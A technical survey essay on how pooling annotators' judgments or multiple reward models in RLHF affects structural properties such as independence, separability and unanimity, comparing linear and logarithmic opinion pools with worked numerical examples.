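# Which structural properties of individual preferences survive when reward models are pooled

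## What is pooled, and which properties are at issue?

A reward model is a learned function that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. AI developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. Pooling means combining several people's judgments, or several reward models, into one. Developers usually pool judgments from many annotators, who do not always agree, and sometimes they also train several reward models and pool those.

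One person's preferences often have a regular structure. For example, someone may prefer correct answers to incorrect ones whatever their length, or may stop caring about style once an answer is wrong. A pooled model may not keep these regularities, even when every person has them. Statisticians have long studied a version of this problem for probabilities, and social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective ones, addresses another for rankings. For reward models, whether a regularity survives depends heavily on which quantity the developer averages.

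### How comparisons become scores

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers train a language model that can follow instructions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. (RLHF is now one stage of several in the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Another is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.)

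The preferences are typically pairwise comparisons: an annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Getting from picks to scores takes an assumption about how the two are related, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Give every response a positive strength p, and let the chance that someone prefers response y to response y′ be p(y) / (p(y) + p(y′)). Now write each strength as e^r, where r can be any real number. The formula becomes

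P(y preferred to y′, given prompt x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities.

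The reward model itself is normally a language model with a small linear layer, the "head", that converts the network's internal state at the end of the response into one number. For each comparison in the data, with y⁺ the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one, training computes the logistic loss

log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))).

This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the annotator's choice. It is about 0.13 if the chosen response leads by two points and about 2.13 if it trails by two. Training adjusts the network's parameters until the total loss over all comparisons is small, which amounts to making the observed choices as probable as possible.

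This loss does not record who made which choice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the standard procedure treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. If the conflicts reflect real differences in preference, fitting one model to everyone's comparisons already pools those preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise notes that the fit gives a single score, not a neutral "human preference", because the score also reflects how the developers sampled the pairs, which model of the labels they assumed and which loss they minimised.

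### How scores become a policy

A policy is the probability distribution over responses that a language model produces for a prompt. In the last step of RLHF, developers look for the policy π that maximises

average reward − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is a penalty for leaving a reference policy π_ref, usually the language model as it stood before this step. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: draw responses from π, take the logarithm of the ratio between their probability under π and under π_ref, and average. The positive number β sets how cheap it is to move away. If one ignores the practical limits of training a network, the best policy has an exact formula:

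π*(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)).

"Proportional" means that one rescales the products so that they sum to 1. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the second answer scores one point higher. The new probabilities are about 36% and 64% with β = 1, and about 7% and 93% with β = 3. Halpern and colleagues warn that, in this way, a pooling error that looks minor in the scores can become large in the policy.

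*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula, except that its β multiplies the penalty, so the exponent is the reward divided by β. The paper also shows that two reward functions imply the same choice probabilities and the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. A person's comparisons therefore cannot determine the zero point of that person's scores. Solving the formula for the reward recovers it from a policy, up to such an amount, which makes it possible to train the policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. In that method, the pooling happens during the policy's training.

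### Why there may be several models

An annotator-specific reward model is fitted to one person's judgments, so two such models differ because their annotators judge differently. One person rarely supplies enough comparisons to train a network. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, therefore use the whole group's data to learn a shared representation of the text, and fit only a short list of weights on it for each person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly uses a separate Bradley–Terry model for each type of person, with linear weights on known common features. Park and colleagues also consider training one model per cluster of like-minded annotators. Using fewer clusters gives each model more data but makes it fit each person less closely.

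An ensemble, by contrast, consists of several reward models trained separately, usually on the same data, whose outputs the developer combines. Its members differ through accidents of training, such as random starting values or the order of the examples. These differences can be large. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same roughly 50,000 comparisons and had them all score the same responses. The variance across the ten averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets, a typical spread of about two points. The gap between the preferred and the rejected response also varied substantially, so the models differed in more than their zero points. However, all ten were linear heads on one frozen language model, which is a narrow sort of ensemble. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared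 ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. The separately pretrained ensembles generalised better, though even their members shared some errors.

In practice the two causes mix. A model fitted to forty comparisons from one annotator reflects both that annotator's taste and plenty of noise. An ensemble can also be built to represent disagreement, as in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which aims to match the share of members favouring a response to the share of people who voted for it. If 70% of annotators choose the first of two responses, a single reward model, read as a ranking, implies a vote share of 100% or 0%, so its squared error is at least 0.3² = 0.09. An ensemble with 70% of its weight on members that rank the first response higher has no error. In the experiments, ensembles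 of two to four members had lower error than the best possible single ranking.

### Five places to pool

Between the annotator's click and the finished language model, a developer can pool at five points:

- Labels: several annotators judge the same pair, and the reward model trains on the majority's choice or on the share of votes.
- Choice probabilities: each person, or each person's model, supplies a chance of choosing each response, and the developer averages the chances.
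- Reward scores: several reward models score a response, and the developer averages the scores.
- Policies: the developer trains one policy per reward model and averages the probabilities they give to each response.
- Model weights: the developer averages the parameters of several networks, entry by entry, and uses the single network that results.

Pooling labels is the least visible kind of pooling. Coyne (2026) writes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that designers often don't explain their choice between a binary label and a percentage, and Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems reduce the votes to a majority label before training. Combining everyone's comparisons in one dataset also pools labels, even if no two annotators see the same pair.

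There are two standard ways to average probability distributions. The linear pool is their weighted arithmetic mean, and the logarithmic pool is their weighted geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one. Park and colleagues collect such distributions directly by asking each annotator to divide 100% among the possible answers rather than pick one. For scores, they study a family of averages with one adjustable parameter, which moves the result from the lowest individual score, through the ordinary mean, to the highest. In 2024, Ramé and colleagues proposed averaging the weights of reward models. This gives the same result as averaging scores when the models are linear in the same fixed features, but generally not when they are deep networks.

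A hypothetical example shows how much it matters where pooling happens. Three annotators compare a short answer with a long one. The first scores the short answer four points higher, and the other two each score the long answer one point higher. All three annotators have equal weight, each votes for the answer they scored higher, and the reference policy gives each answer a probability of 50%.

| What is pooled | Share for the short answer |
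|---|---|
| Labels, by majority vote | 0% |
| Labels, by share of votes | 33% |
| Choice probabilities, by linear pool | 51% |
| Reward scores, by the mean | 66% |
| Policies, by the mean, with β = 2 | 41% |

The short answer wins in two rows and loses in three, even though the people and their preferences are the same in every row. Pooling scores counts the full strength of the first annotator's preference, while pooling labels gives it no more weight than a mild one.

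### The properties

Answers to the prompt "Tell me something about Rome" might vary in four features: length (short or long), topic (food or history), correctness, and style (plain or ornate).

Context-independence holds when the comparison of two responses does not depend on which others are in the menu, the set of responses on offer or being compared. Someone who prefers the short answer to the long one should not switch because a third, much longer answer is added. A stricter form, for choice probabilities, requires the odds between the two to stay the same as well. If a person picks the short answer over the long one three times in four, and a third answer takes 20% of the picks, the short answer must get 60% and the long one 20%. Dependence on the prompt does not count as a violation, and the same person may want long answers when the prompt asks for an essay. Dai and Fleisig (2024),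 in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, make this explicit by treating the prompt and the response together as the thing people evaluate. A finished reward model scores responses one at a time, so its comparison of two responses does not depend on what else is on offer. The menu can still affect those scores through training, since under idealised conditions Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda score, the average share of people who prefer a response to a randomly drawn alternative.

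Separability concerns the features of an answer and comes in two grades. Preferences are ordinally separable when the preferred version of each feature does not depend on the other features. An annotator who always prefers a plain style, whatever the answer's length, correctness or topic, meets this condition for style, but one who prefers short answers plain and long answers ornate does not.

Additive separability is stricter because it requires the score to be a sum of terms, one for each feature. Correctness might add three points, brevity one and plain style half a point, with each amount the same across all answers. If brevity adds one point to an answer about food and two to an answer about history, it raises both scores but by different amounts, so the preferences can be ordinally separable while the score is not additive. The linear reward functions common in theoretical work, including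 those of Dai and Fleisig, are additive in the features they use. But those features are often coordinates of a network's internal representation, and a single coordinate may respond to the combination "long and ornate". A score can therefore be additive in the network's features without being additive in length and style.

A person is conditionally indifferent to a feature if they do not care about it as long as a stated condition holds. For example, an annotator may give a wrong answer the same score whether its style is plain or ornate, but care about style among correct answers. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives 50% for a choice between the plain and ornate versions of a wrong answer. An additive score cannot represent this annotator, because a change of style changes the score by the same amount whether the answer is correct or wrong. Ordinal separability is compatible with conditional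 indifference if it allows a preference to become indifference under some conditions but not to reverse.

Unanimity is a property of the relation between individual preferences and the pooled model, not of any one person's preferences. If everyone prefers one response to another, such as a correct short answer to an incorrect long one, the pooled model must give it the higher score. Dai and Fleisig add a margin, so that if everyone's score gap exceeds some amount ε, the pooled gap must exceed ε too, including for responses and people absent from the training data. Complete agreement is rare in practice, but Halpern and colleagues defend the requirement, arguing that a procedure that violates it ignores the strongest possible evidence of consensus among annotators.

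### The test

Each property survives pooling if the output has it whenever all the inputs do. For unanimity, this means that when all the inputs agree on one comparison, the output agrees with them. Endriss and Grandi (2016), in *Graph Aggregation*, call a pooling rule "collectively rational" with respect to a property if the property always survives. They study networks of arrows, where an arrow from x to y can mean that someone ranks x above y. In one of their examples, one person's network contains only the arrow from x to y, and another's contains only the arrow from y to z. Both networks are trivially transitive, because neither contains a chain of two arrows. A rule that keeps every arrow anybody drew produces the chain from x through y to z without the arrow from x to z, so the pooled network is not transitive.

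The test requires every annotator to have the property, but not in the same way. For example, one annotator may always favour short answers and another always long ones, and both are ordinally separable for length. The property must also survive pooling in every case, so a single counterexample, however contrived, is enough for failure, and a pass requires a proof that covers every possible set of inputs. Experiments are needed to find out how often such failures occur with real annotators.

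Whether a property survives pooling is also a separate question from whether it should. Endriss and Grandi list the conditions that make a rule fair or well behaved separately from the properties it preserves. Coyne's analysis shows why the answer to the second question depends on the annotators' role. If annotators extend the designers' judgments, disagreement is noise and a majority label will often do. If they supply evidence about a community's standards, the aim is to estimate the spread of opinion, so a percentage is more suitable. If they have authority to decide as representatives of the public, the right rule depends on further arguments about fairness. Some regularities in preferences are defects, such as the biases towards long outputs and flattering text that Dai and Fleisig mention. Annotators who favour the longer answer whatever its other features have ordinally separable preferences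 for length, and a rule that preserves this structure may pass their bias on to the reward model intact.

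## What happens to independence when probabilities are pooled?

Two events are independent if learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other. The probability that both happen is then the product of their separate probabilities. Even if every member of a group considers two events independent, the events may well be correlated in the distribution that results from pooling the members' probabilities. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, trace this observation to the statistician Udny Yule in 1903.

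Research on opinion pooling mostly concerns experts' beliefs about the world, but its formulas apply to any probability distributions, including choice probabilities and language models' policies.

### The two pools and their axioms

Take a finite set of states, exactly one of which is the true one. An event is a set of states, and its probability is the sum of theirs. Person i gives state s the probability pᵢ(s) and has a weight wᵢ. The weights are not negative and sum to 1. The linear pool is

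p(s) = w₁p₁(s) + … + wₙpₙ(s),

and the logarithmic pool, which philosophers often call the geometric pool, is

p(s) = p₁(s)^w₁ · … · pₙ(s)^wₙ / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all states. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, imagine three epidemiologists who give 20%, 60% and 70% for the eradication of polio by 2030. With equal weights, the linear pool is 50%. The geometric means for "eradicated" and "not eradicated" are about 0.438 and 0.458, which sum to less than 1, so one has to rescale them, and the logarithmic pool comes to about 49%. The two can also differ drastically. If one person with positive weight gives a state zero probability, the logarithmic pool gives it zero too, whatever the others believe.

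To choose between such formulas, researchers write down conditions, or axioms, that a good pooling rule might meet:

- Unanimity: if everyone has the same distribution, the pool is that distribution. (For reward models, unanimity concerns agreement on a single comparison.)
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose distribution is always the result.
- Marginalisation: the pooled probability of an event depends only on the individual probabilities of that event. It therefore makes no difference whether one pools first and then ignores some distinctions between states, or the other way round.
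- External Bayesianity: if everyone learns the same fact, updating first and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating.
- Proportional dependence on states: the ratio between the pooled probabilities of two states depends only on the individual probabilities of those two states.

Marginalisation and unanimity together single out the linear pool if there are at least three states. Wagner (2014), in *Arithmetic Probability Pooling*, proves a version in which the pooled probability of each state depends only on the individual probabilities of that state, and a state to which everyone gives zero keeps zero. Let the group's probabilities for three states be X, Y and 1 − X − Y, where each letter stands for a list with one number per person. Now move everyone's probability for the first state over to the second. The pooled probability of the third state cannot change,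 because nobody's probability for it has changed, and that of the first state falls to zero. The second must therefore gain exactly what the first lost:

f₂(X + Y) = f₁(X) + f₂(Y).

Setting Y to zero shows that f₁ and f₂ are the same function. A nonnegative function that turns sums into sums in this way must be a weighted sum of the individual probabilities.

Christian Genest proved the corresponding result for the logarithmic pool. Among rules that make each state's pooled probability proportional to a function of the individual probabilities for that state, it is the only one that satisfies both unanimity and external Bayesianity, which requires that updating before pooling give the same result as updating afterward. To update on evidence, each person multiplies the probability of every state by a likelihood, which is the same for everyone, and then divides by a constant that differs from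 person to person. A geometric mean combines these constants into one factor that rescaling removes, but in an arithmetic mean they don't cancel. *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity* (Wagner, 2010) shows that external Bayesianity is equivalent to a similar condition for uncertain evidence.

| Condition | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity about the whole distribution | yes | yes |
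| Unanimity about one event's probability | yes | no |
| Marginalisation | yes | no |
| External Bayesianity | no | yes |
| Proportional dependence on states | yes | yes |

An example from Elkin and Pettigrew illustrates the second row. Rodrigo gives heavy rain, light rain and no rain probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and Stefan gives them 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, so both consider rain and no rain equally likely. The geometric mean for each kind of rain is about 0.236, which is less than the ordinary average of 0.25, so after rescaling, the logarithmic pool gives no rain a probability of about 51.5%. If they had been asked only about rain and no rain, the pool would have given no rain 50%.

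### How averaging creates a correlation

Pennock and Wellman give an example with two equally weighted experts who both consider two events independent. One expert gives each event a 50% chance. The other gives the first event an 80% chance and the second 60%.

| State | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both happen | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.365 | 0.3670 |
| Only the first | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.285 | 0.2997 |
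| Only the second | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.185 | 0.1835 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.165 | 0.1498 |

(The paper prints 0.41 for "only the first" in the linear pool, which is a misprint, since the four numbers must sum to 1.)

In the linear pool, the first event has probability 0.65 and the second 0.55. Their product is 0.3575, but the pooled probability that both happen is 0.365, so the events have become positively correlated. In the logarithmic pool, the probabilities are about 0.667 and 0.551, and their product exactly equals the pooled probability that both happen, so the events remain independent.

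The correlation arises because the linear pool is the distribution one would get by tossing a fair coin to decide which expert is right. The second expert considered the first event more likely, so if it happens, the chance that this expert is right rises from 50% to about 62%. This expert also gives the second event a higher probability, so its chance rises too, from 55% to about 56%.

For two people with weights w and 1 − w who give the events probabilities a₁, b₁ and a₂, b₂, the gap between the pooled probability of both events and the product of the pooled probabilities is

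w(1 − w)(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂).

In the example, the gap is 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0075. It can be much larger. If one expert gives both events 90% and the other gives both 10%, the linear pool gives 41% for both happening, while the product of the pooled probabilities is 25%. The gap is zero only if one person has all the weight or the two agree on the probability of at least one of the events. Elkin and Pettigrew attribute this theorem to Robert Laddaga, who raised the problem in 1977, and to Lehrer and Wagner's *Probability amalgamation and the independence issue* (1983). In a larger group, the gap is the weighted covariance between people's probabilities for the first event and their probabilities for the second, so it can also be zero by chance, when people who give the first event a higher probability don't tend to give the second a higher or lower one.

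### Why no other rule solves the problem

The logarithmic pool always preserves the independence of two yes-or-no events when they are the only events in the model, which then has just four states. Genest and Wagner proved in 1987 that with five or more states, no rule with proportional dependence on states preserves every independence on which the group agrees, unless it is a dictatorship.

One could object that preserving every independence is too strong a requirement. In a model with seven basic events, it covers independences hardly anyone cares about, such as that of "the third happens without the seventh" from "the seventh happens, or the fourth happens without the second". Pennock and Wellman therefore require a rule to preserve independence only between the basic events themselves, which they call primary events. They show that even this weaker requirement is incompatible with proportional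 dependence on states, unanimity and non-dictatorship taken together.

Their proof uses three events, A, B and C, where everyone considers A and B independent. Neither A nor B happens in two of the possible states. The one in which C happens has probability x, and the one in which C does not happen has probability y. The independence of A and B depends on x + y but not on how that sum is divided, so the division can change while everything else stays fixed. Before rescaling, the pooled value of each state is some function g of the individual probabilities for that state. The pool can keep A and B independent under every division only if g(x) + g(y) depends only on x + y. As in Wagner's proof, g must then be a weighted sum, except that here it may include an added constant. Unanimity makes the constant zero, which leaves the linear pool, and the example with the two experts has already shown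 that the linear pool does not preserve independence.

Unanimity is necessary here. Without it, a useless rule that ignores everybody and gives all states the same probability would keep every agreed independence between primary events, because it makes all primary events independent.

### What the logarithmic pool does keep

Suppose rain is the only link between traffic jams and umbrella sales. The two are correlated, but they become independent once we know whether it rained. An event is "Markov independent" of some others if it is independent of them given the outcomes of all the remaining events in the model. Pennock and Wellman prove that the logarithmic pool keeps every Markov independence that the group agrees on.

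The reason is that such a distribution splits into factors. Each person's probability for a state is one number that depends on rain and traffic, multiplied by another that depends on rain and umbrellas. The geometric mean of a product is the product of the geometric means, so the pool splits in the same way, and rescaling divides everything by a single constant. Arithmetic means have no such property. (If people disagree about which events are directly linked, the logarithmic pool needs at most the links that at least one of them includes.)

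The argument fails when two independent causes share an effect. Suppose two coins are tossed and then a bell may ring. Two experts agree that the coins are fair and independent, and that the bell has a 50% chance of ringing unless both coins land heads. If both land heads, one expert puts the chance of ringing at 90% and the other at 10%. The experts therefore give "two heads and the bell rings" probabilities of 0.225 and 0.025, whose geometric mean is 0.075. "Two heads and silence" has the same geometric mean, so two heads has a total of 0.15 before rescaling, while each of the other three results of the tosses has 0.25. After rescaling, the probability of two heads is 16.7%, and each coin has a 44.4% chance of landing heads. If the coins were still independent, the probability of two heads would be 19.8%.

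The logarithmic pool therefore makes two fair coins unfair and correlated, although the experts disagree only about the bell. For each result of the tosses, the pool takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities that the bell rings, and does the same for silence. The two means sum to 1 if the experts agree and to less than 1 if they disagree, so the pool lowers the probability of results for which they disagree about the bell. The example also has no Markov independence to preserve, since for both experts the coins are correlated given whether the bell rang. The linear pool, which did worse in the first example, gives the right answer here, with a 50% chance of heads for each coin and 25% for two heads.

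A modeller might try to preserve the structure by pooling it piece by piece, starting with the probabilities of the causes and then pooling the conditional probability of the effect given each combination of causes. Pennock and Wellman show that the result then depends on the order in which the events are described. Suppose one expert gives A 20%, and B 40% if A happens and 60% if it does not. The other gives A 80%, and B 80% and 30% in the same two cases. Averaging the probability of A and the probability of B given A yields a 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% probability that both happen. Describing the same beliefs starting with B and then averaging yields about 33%. No rule that pools piece by piece avoids this problem while also meeting unanimity and non-dictatorship.

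Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, divide events into basic ones, such as "rain" and "heat", and combinations, such as "rain and heat". They require the pooled probability of an event to depend only on the individual probabilities of that event if the event is basic. The probability of "rain and heat" can then be calculated from the pooled probabilities of rain and of heat, together with a pooled estimate of their correlation. In the example of the two experts, both experts' correlations are zero, so the pooled probability of both events would be 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.3575 and independence would survive. However, proportional dependence on states no longer holds. That seems a fairly small loss in this case, since it is hard to see why the probability of a combination should not depend on what people think of its parts.

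### Should a pool preserve independence?

Intuitively, if every expert agrees that two things are independent, a summary of their views should presumably not imply a connection. Elkin and Pettigrew add a practical argument for preserving independence, which they credit to Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli: if a group's pooled probabilities lose an independence that all its members agree on, the group will accept a set of bets that are certain to lose it money.

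That argument also assumes that the group acts on its members' shared belief in independence. The linear pool is a coherent probability distribution, so nobody can extract a sure profit from a group that takes all its prices from it. If the group also acts on the belief in independence, it might set two prices for a bet that pays $100 if both events happen: $36.50, using the pooled probability of both, and $35.75, using the product of their separate pooled probabilities. A bookmaker could buy at the lower price, sell at the higher one, and keep 75 cents whatever happened. The group could protect itself by always using the pooled distribution, but its members would then be acting on a correlation that none of them believes in.

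Pennock and Wellman read Genest and Wagner's theorem as a strong case against requiring pooling to preserve independence, since the requirement rules out almost every reasonable rule. Lehrer and Wagner considered the loss of independence harmless because groups will rarely be interested in the correlations that pooling introduces. Elkin and Pettigrew disagree, for the practical reason just given.

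There is a better defence of the linear pool, I think it is fair to say, in the source of the correlation.

If the group does not know which expert to trust, the outcome of the first event is evidence about the second because it is evidence about the experts. Elkin and Pettigrew make a related point with two people at a horse race. Daniel thinks the horse Sugar probably won yesterday, and Fang thinks she probably lost. They then learn that she won. It seems natural to give Daniel's opinion about today's race more weight, and the linear pool does this. Howard Raiffa proved that updating the linear pool is the same as updating each person's probabilities and multiplying each weight by the probability that person gave to the evidence, then rescaling the weights. If Daniel had given Sugar an 80% chance of having won and Fang had given her 20%, equal weights would become 80% and 20%. External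 Bayesianity forbids this change of weights, so it is a less obvious requirement than it first appears.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, argue more generally that axioms cannot settle which rule is correct, because this depends on how the reports came about. They consider two sources that answer the same yes-or-no question with probabilities of 30% and 80%:

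- If one of the two sources applies and the other does not, and each is equally likely to be the relevant one, the correct answer is the average, 55%.
- If both sources repeat the same evidence, the equal-weight logarithmic pool is correct. For identical reports it returns the shared figure, and for 30% and 80% the formula gives 57%.
- If the sources started from the same 50% prior and saw separate evidence, independent given the true answer, one should multiply their odds, which gives 63%.

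Their simulations cover only two sources and yes-or-no questions, so they do not directly test whether pooling preserves independence. But the first case is the one in which the correlation in the linear pool carries information.

In *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, Wagner (2011) confirms that if the experts have equal weight and the rule pools state by state, it is impossible, with a few exceptions, to preserve every independence they share. Under looser conditions, one can preserve the independence of any finite list of variables fixed in advance. Wagner's 2009 version of the paper distinguishes finding a single rule that works for every possible set of opinions, which is the subject of the impossibility theorems, from pooling the one set of opinions at hand, where it is possible to preserve the independences that matter. This seems the most useful answer for a modeller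 who knows which independences are important, but someone still has to choose them.

Recent defences of geometric pooling rest mainly on how it behaves as a way of learning from others. A Bayesian can treat another person's opinion as evidence and update on it. Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, ask when a pooling formula gives the same result as this procedure. If everyone starts from a common prior, the geometric pool can do so, but under standard assumptions the linear pool can only in trivial cases.

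Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Jeffrey Pooling*, favour multiplying the probabilities and rescaling, without first taking a root. They show that if someone consults several peers and updates their other beliefs after each revised opinion by Jeffrey conditionalization, the usual method for uncertain evidence, this is the only standard rule under which the order of consultation makes no difference. Multiplication can also produce more confidence than any individual has. In a case from the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor who is 97% sure of a dosage learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% sure. Arguably the doctor should become more confident, but the linear pool gives 96.5%. Multiplication keeps Markov independence for the same reason the logarithmic pool does, and it fails in the same way for the coins and the bell.

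A group can also keep the set of its members' distributions instead of combining them into one. Elkin and Pettigrew show that this meets all the conditions on their list, suitably restated for sets, including the preservation of independence. Adding all the weighted averages of those distributions to the set loses independence again, because most of the averages contain the correlation. Even without the averages, one extremist can stretch the group's range for an event to between 1% and 99%, and there are no weights with which to discount that person. A set also doesn't provide a single number to act on, which a reward model has to produce.

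### Why probabilities escape dictatorship

Despite these difficulties, probabilities are easier to pool than rankings. In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, Dietrich and List (2017) compare pooling probabilities, yes-or-no judgments and preference orderings. They impose two analogous conditions in each case. The group's view on an issue may depend only on the individuals' views on that issue, and the group must accept whatever everyone accepts with certainty. These conditions lead to the linear pool for probabilities, but to dictatorship for judgments and preference orderings. The result for preferences is Arrow's theorem.

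The results hold for many sets of events, including some that don't contain every logical combination. For example, a committee may want probabilities for a blizzard and for a rise in interest rates without needing one for "a blizzard or a rise in interest rates". Dietrich and List also apply their results to statements of the form "x is better than y", to which each person assigns a probability. That probability can represent uncertainty about whether x is objectively better, or a vague preference. Either way, each person's probabilities must be consistent with some distribution over complete rankings, and a weighted average of consistent probabilities is also consistent.

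The three problems differ because of the values that an opinion can take. The midpoint between 0 and 1, 0.5, is a valid probability but not a valid yes-or-no answer. Wagner's 2014 lecture reports a theorem for cases where probabilities may take only finitely many values, such as whole percentages, and there are at least three states. If the pooled probability of each state depends only on the individual probabilities of that state, the pooling rule either copies one person or always gives the same answer. Yes-or-no judgments are the special case in which the only values are 0 and 1.

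Averaging remains usable in practice, even though people always report probabilities to a limited number of digits, because the theorem applies only when the pooled probabilities must use the same limited set of values as the reports. If two experts report 25% and 26%, their average of 25.5% is not a whole percentage, but the pool can give that answer if it is allowed one more digit.

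## What changes when scores are averaged instead of choice probabilities?

Averaging reward scores amounts to logarithmic pooling, and mixing many annotators' labels in one dataset amounts to linear pooling. Most of what statisticians know about these two kinds of pooling therefore applies to reward models.

### Averaging scores is logarithmic pooling

Let rᵢ(y) be the score that person i's reward model gives to response y, leaving out the prompt. If a developer trains a separate policy for each person, with the same reference policy and the same β, the formula from the first section gives the best policy for person i:

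πᵢ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(β rᵢ(y)),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". (*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this formula to the Gibbs distribution of statistical physics and to control theory, and notes that research on language models largely rediscovered it.) Now suppose the developer instead averages the scores, with weights wᵢ that sum to 1, and trains one policy on the result. Because the weights sum to 1, the reference policy splits into one factor per person:

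π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(β Σ wᵢrᵢ(y)) = Π [π_ref(y) · exp(β rᵢ(y))]^wᵢ ∝ Π πᵢ(y)^wᵢ.

The last expression is the logarithmic pool of the individual policies. In the first section's example, one annotator scores a short answer four points above a long one, and the other two score it one point below. With β = 2, their policies choose the short answer with probabilities of about 99.97%, 12% and 12%. The logarithmic pool of these policies gives it 79%, as does a single policy trained on the mean score. The arithmetic mean of the policies was 41%.

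The identity describes ideal policies, which real training only approximates. It also assumes that every person's policy uses the same β. If one used a larger β, that person would have more influence on the pool. Different reference policies are less of a problem. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) shows that a weighted sum of penalties for diverging from several reference policies has the same effect as one penalty for diverging from their geometric mean.

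*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) makes the connection explicit and then drops the requirement that weights be positive and sum to 1. Larger weights concentrate the policy on the highest-scoring responses, and a negative weight can make use of a reward model that tends to be wrong. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) points out that the same algebra applies to any network that adds several sets of scores before converting them into probabilities.

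Under Luce's rule, the chance of picking a response with score r from a menu is its strength, e^r, divided by the total strength of everything in the menu. For two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If everyone follows Luce's rule, averaging their scores is the same as taking the logarithmic pool of their choice probabilities in every menu.

### Mixing labels is linear pooling

When a dataset combines many people's comparisons, each label comes from one of them. If person i supplies a share wᵢ of the labels for every pair, the chance that a label favours y over y′ is

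Σ wᵢ σ(rᵢ(y) − rᵢ(y′)),

which is the linear pool of the individual choice probabilities. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) defines the preference of a population in this way. Lee and colleagues compare the linear pool to a random dictatorship, in which a lottery decides whose view counts each time.

Under Luce's rule, the odds between two options don't depend on what else is in the menu. Averaging choice probabilities across annotators breaks this property. Suppose annotator 1 gives options A, B and C strengths of 9, 1 and 90, annotator 2 gives them 1, 9 and 10, and each supplies half the choices. When only A and B are offered, each is chosen 50% of the time, but when C is added, A is chosen 7% of the time and B 23%.

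| | A | B | C | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1, without C | 90% | 10% | – | 9:1 |
| Annotator 2, without C | 10% | 90% | – | 1:9 |
| Linear pool, without C | 50% | 50% | – | 1:1 |
| Logarithmic pool, without C | 50% | 50% | – | 1:1 |
| Annotator 1, with C | 9% | 1% | 90% | 9:1 |
| Annotator 2, with C | 5% | 45% | 50% | 1:9 |
| Linear pool, with C | 7% | 23% | 70% | 7:23 |
| Logarithmic pool, with C | 8.3% | 8.3% | 83.3% | 1:1 |

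Neither annotator changes their mind about A and B. But annotator 1 chooses C 90% of the time and annotator 2 only half the time, so annotator 2, who prefers B, makes five out of six of the remaining choices. The logarithmic pool avoids this problem because each option's pooled strength is the geometric mean of its individual strengths, whatever other options are on the menu.

This difference follows from external Bayesianity, which the logarithmic pool satisfies and the linear pool does not. Under Luce's rule, removing C from the menu changes the probabilities in the same way as learning that the choice was not C.

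Mixing can also violate the Bradley–Terry model when every menu has just two options. Suppose one annotator has odds of 9:1 for A over B and for B over C, and therefore 81:1 for A over C, while another is indifferent among all three. The average probability of choosing A over B is 0.7, and so is the average probability of choosing B over C. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those two pairs has odds of 7:3 for each, so it predicts odds of 49:9 for A over C, or a probability of 0.845. The mixture's actual probability is the average of 0.988 and 0.5, which is 0.744.

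No scores can reproduce all three numbers. A reward model trained equally often on each pair would predict about 66%, 66% and 79%. It would still rank A above B above C, so only the strengths of the preferences are wrong here. With larger menus, the ranking can be wrong too.

### A family that contains both pools

In the adjustable family of averages that Park and colleagues study, the pooled score of a response for N people with equal weight is

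(1/α) · log[(e^(αr₁) + … + e^(αr_N)) / N].

where α is the adjustable parameter. When annotators report probabilities directly, the pooled probability of an answer is proportional to

(p₁^α + … + p_N^α)^(1/α).

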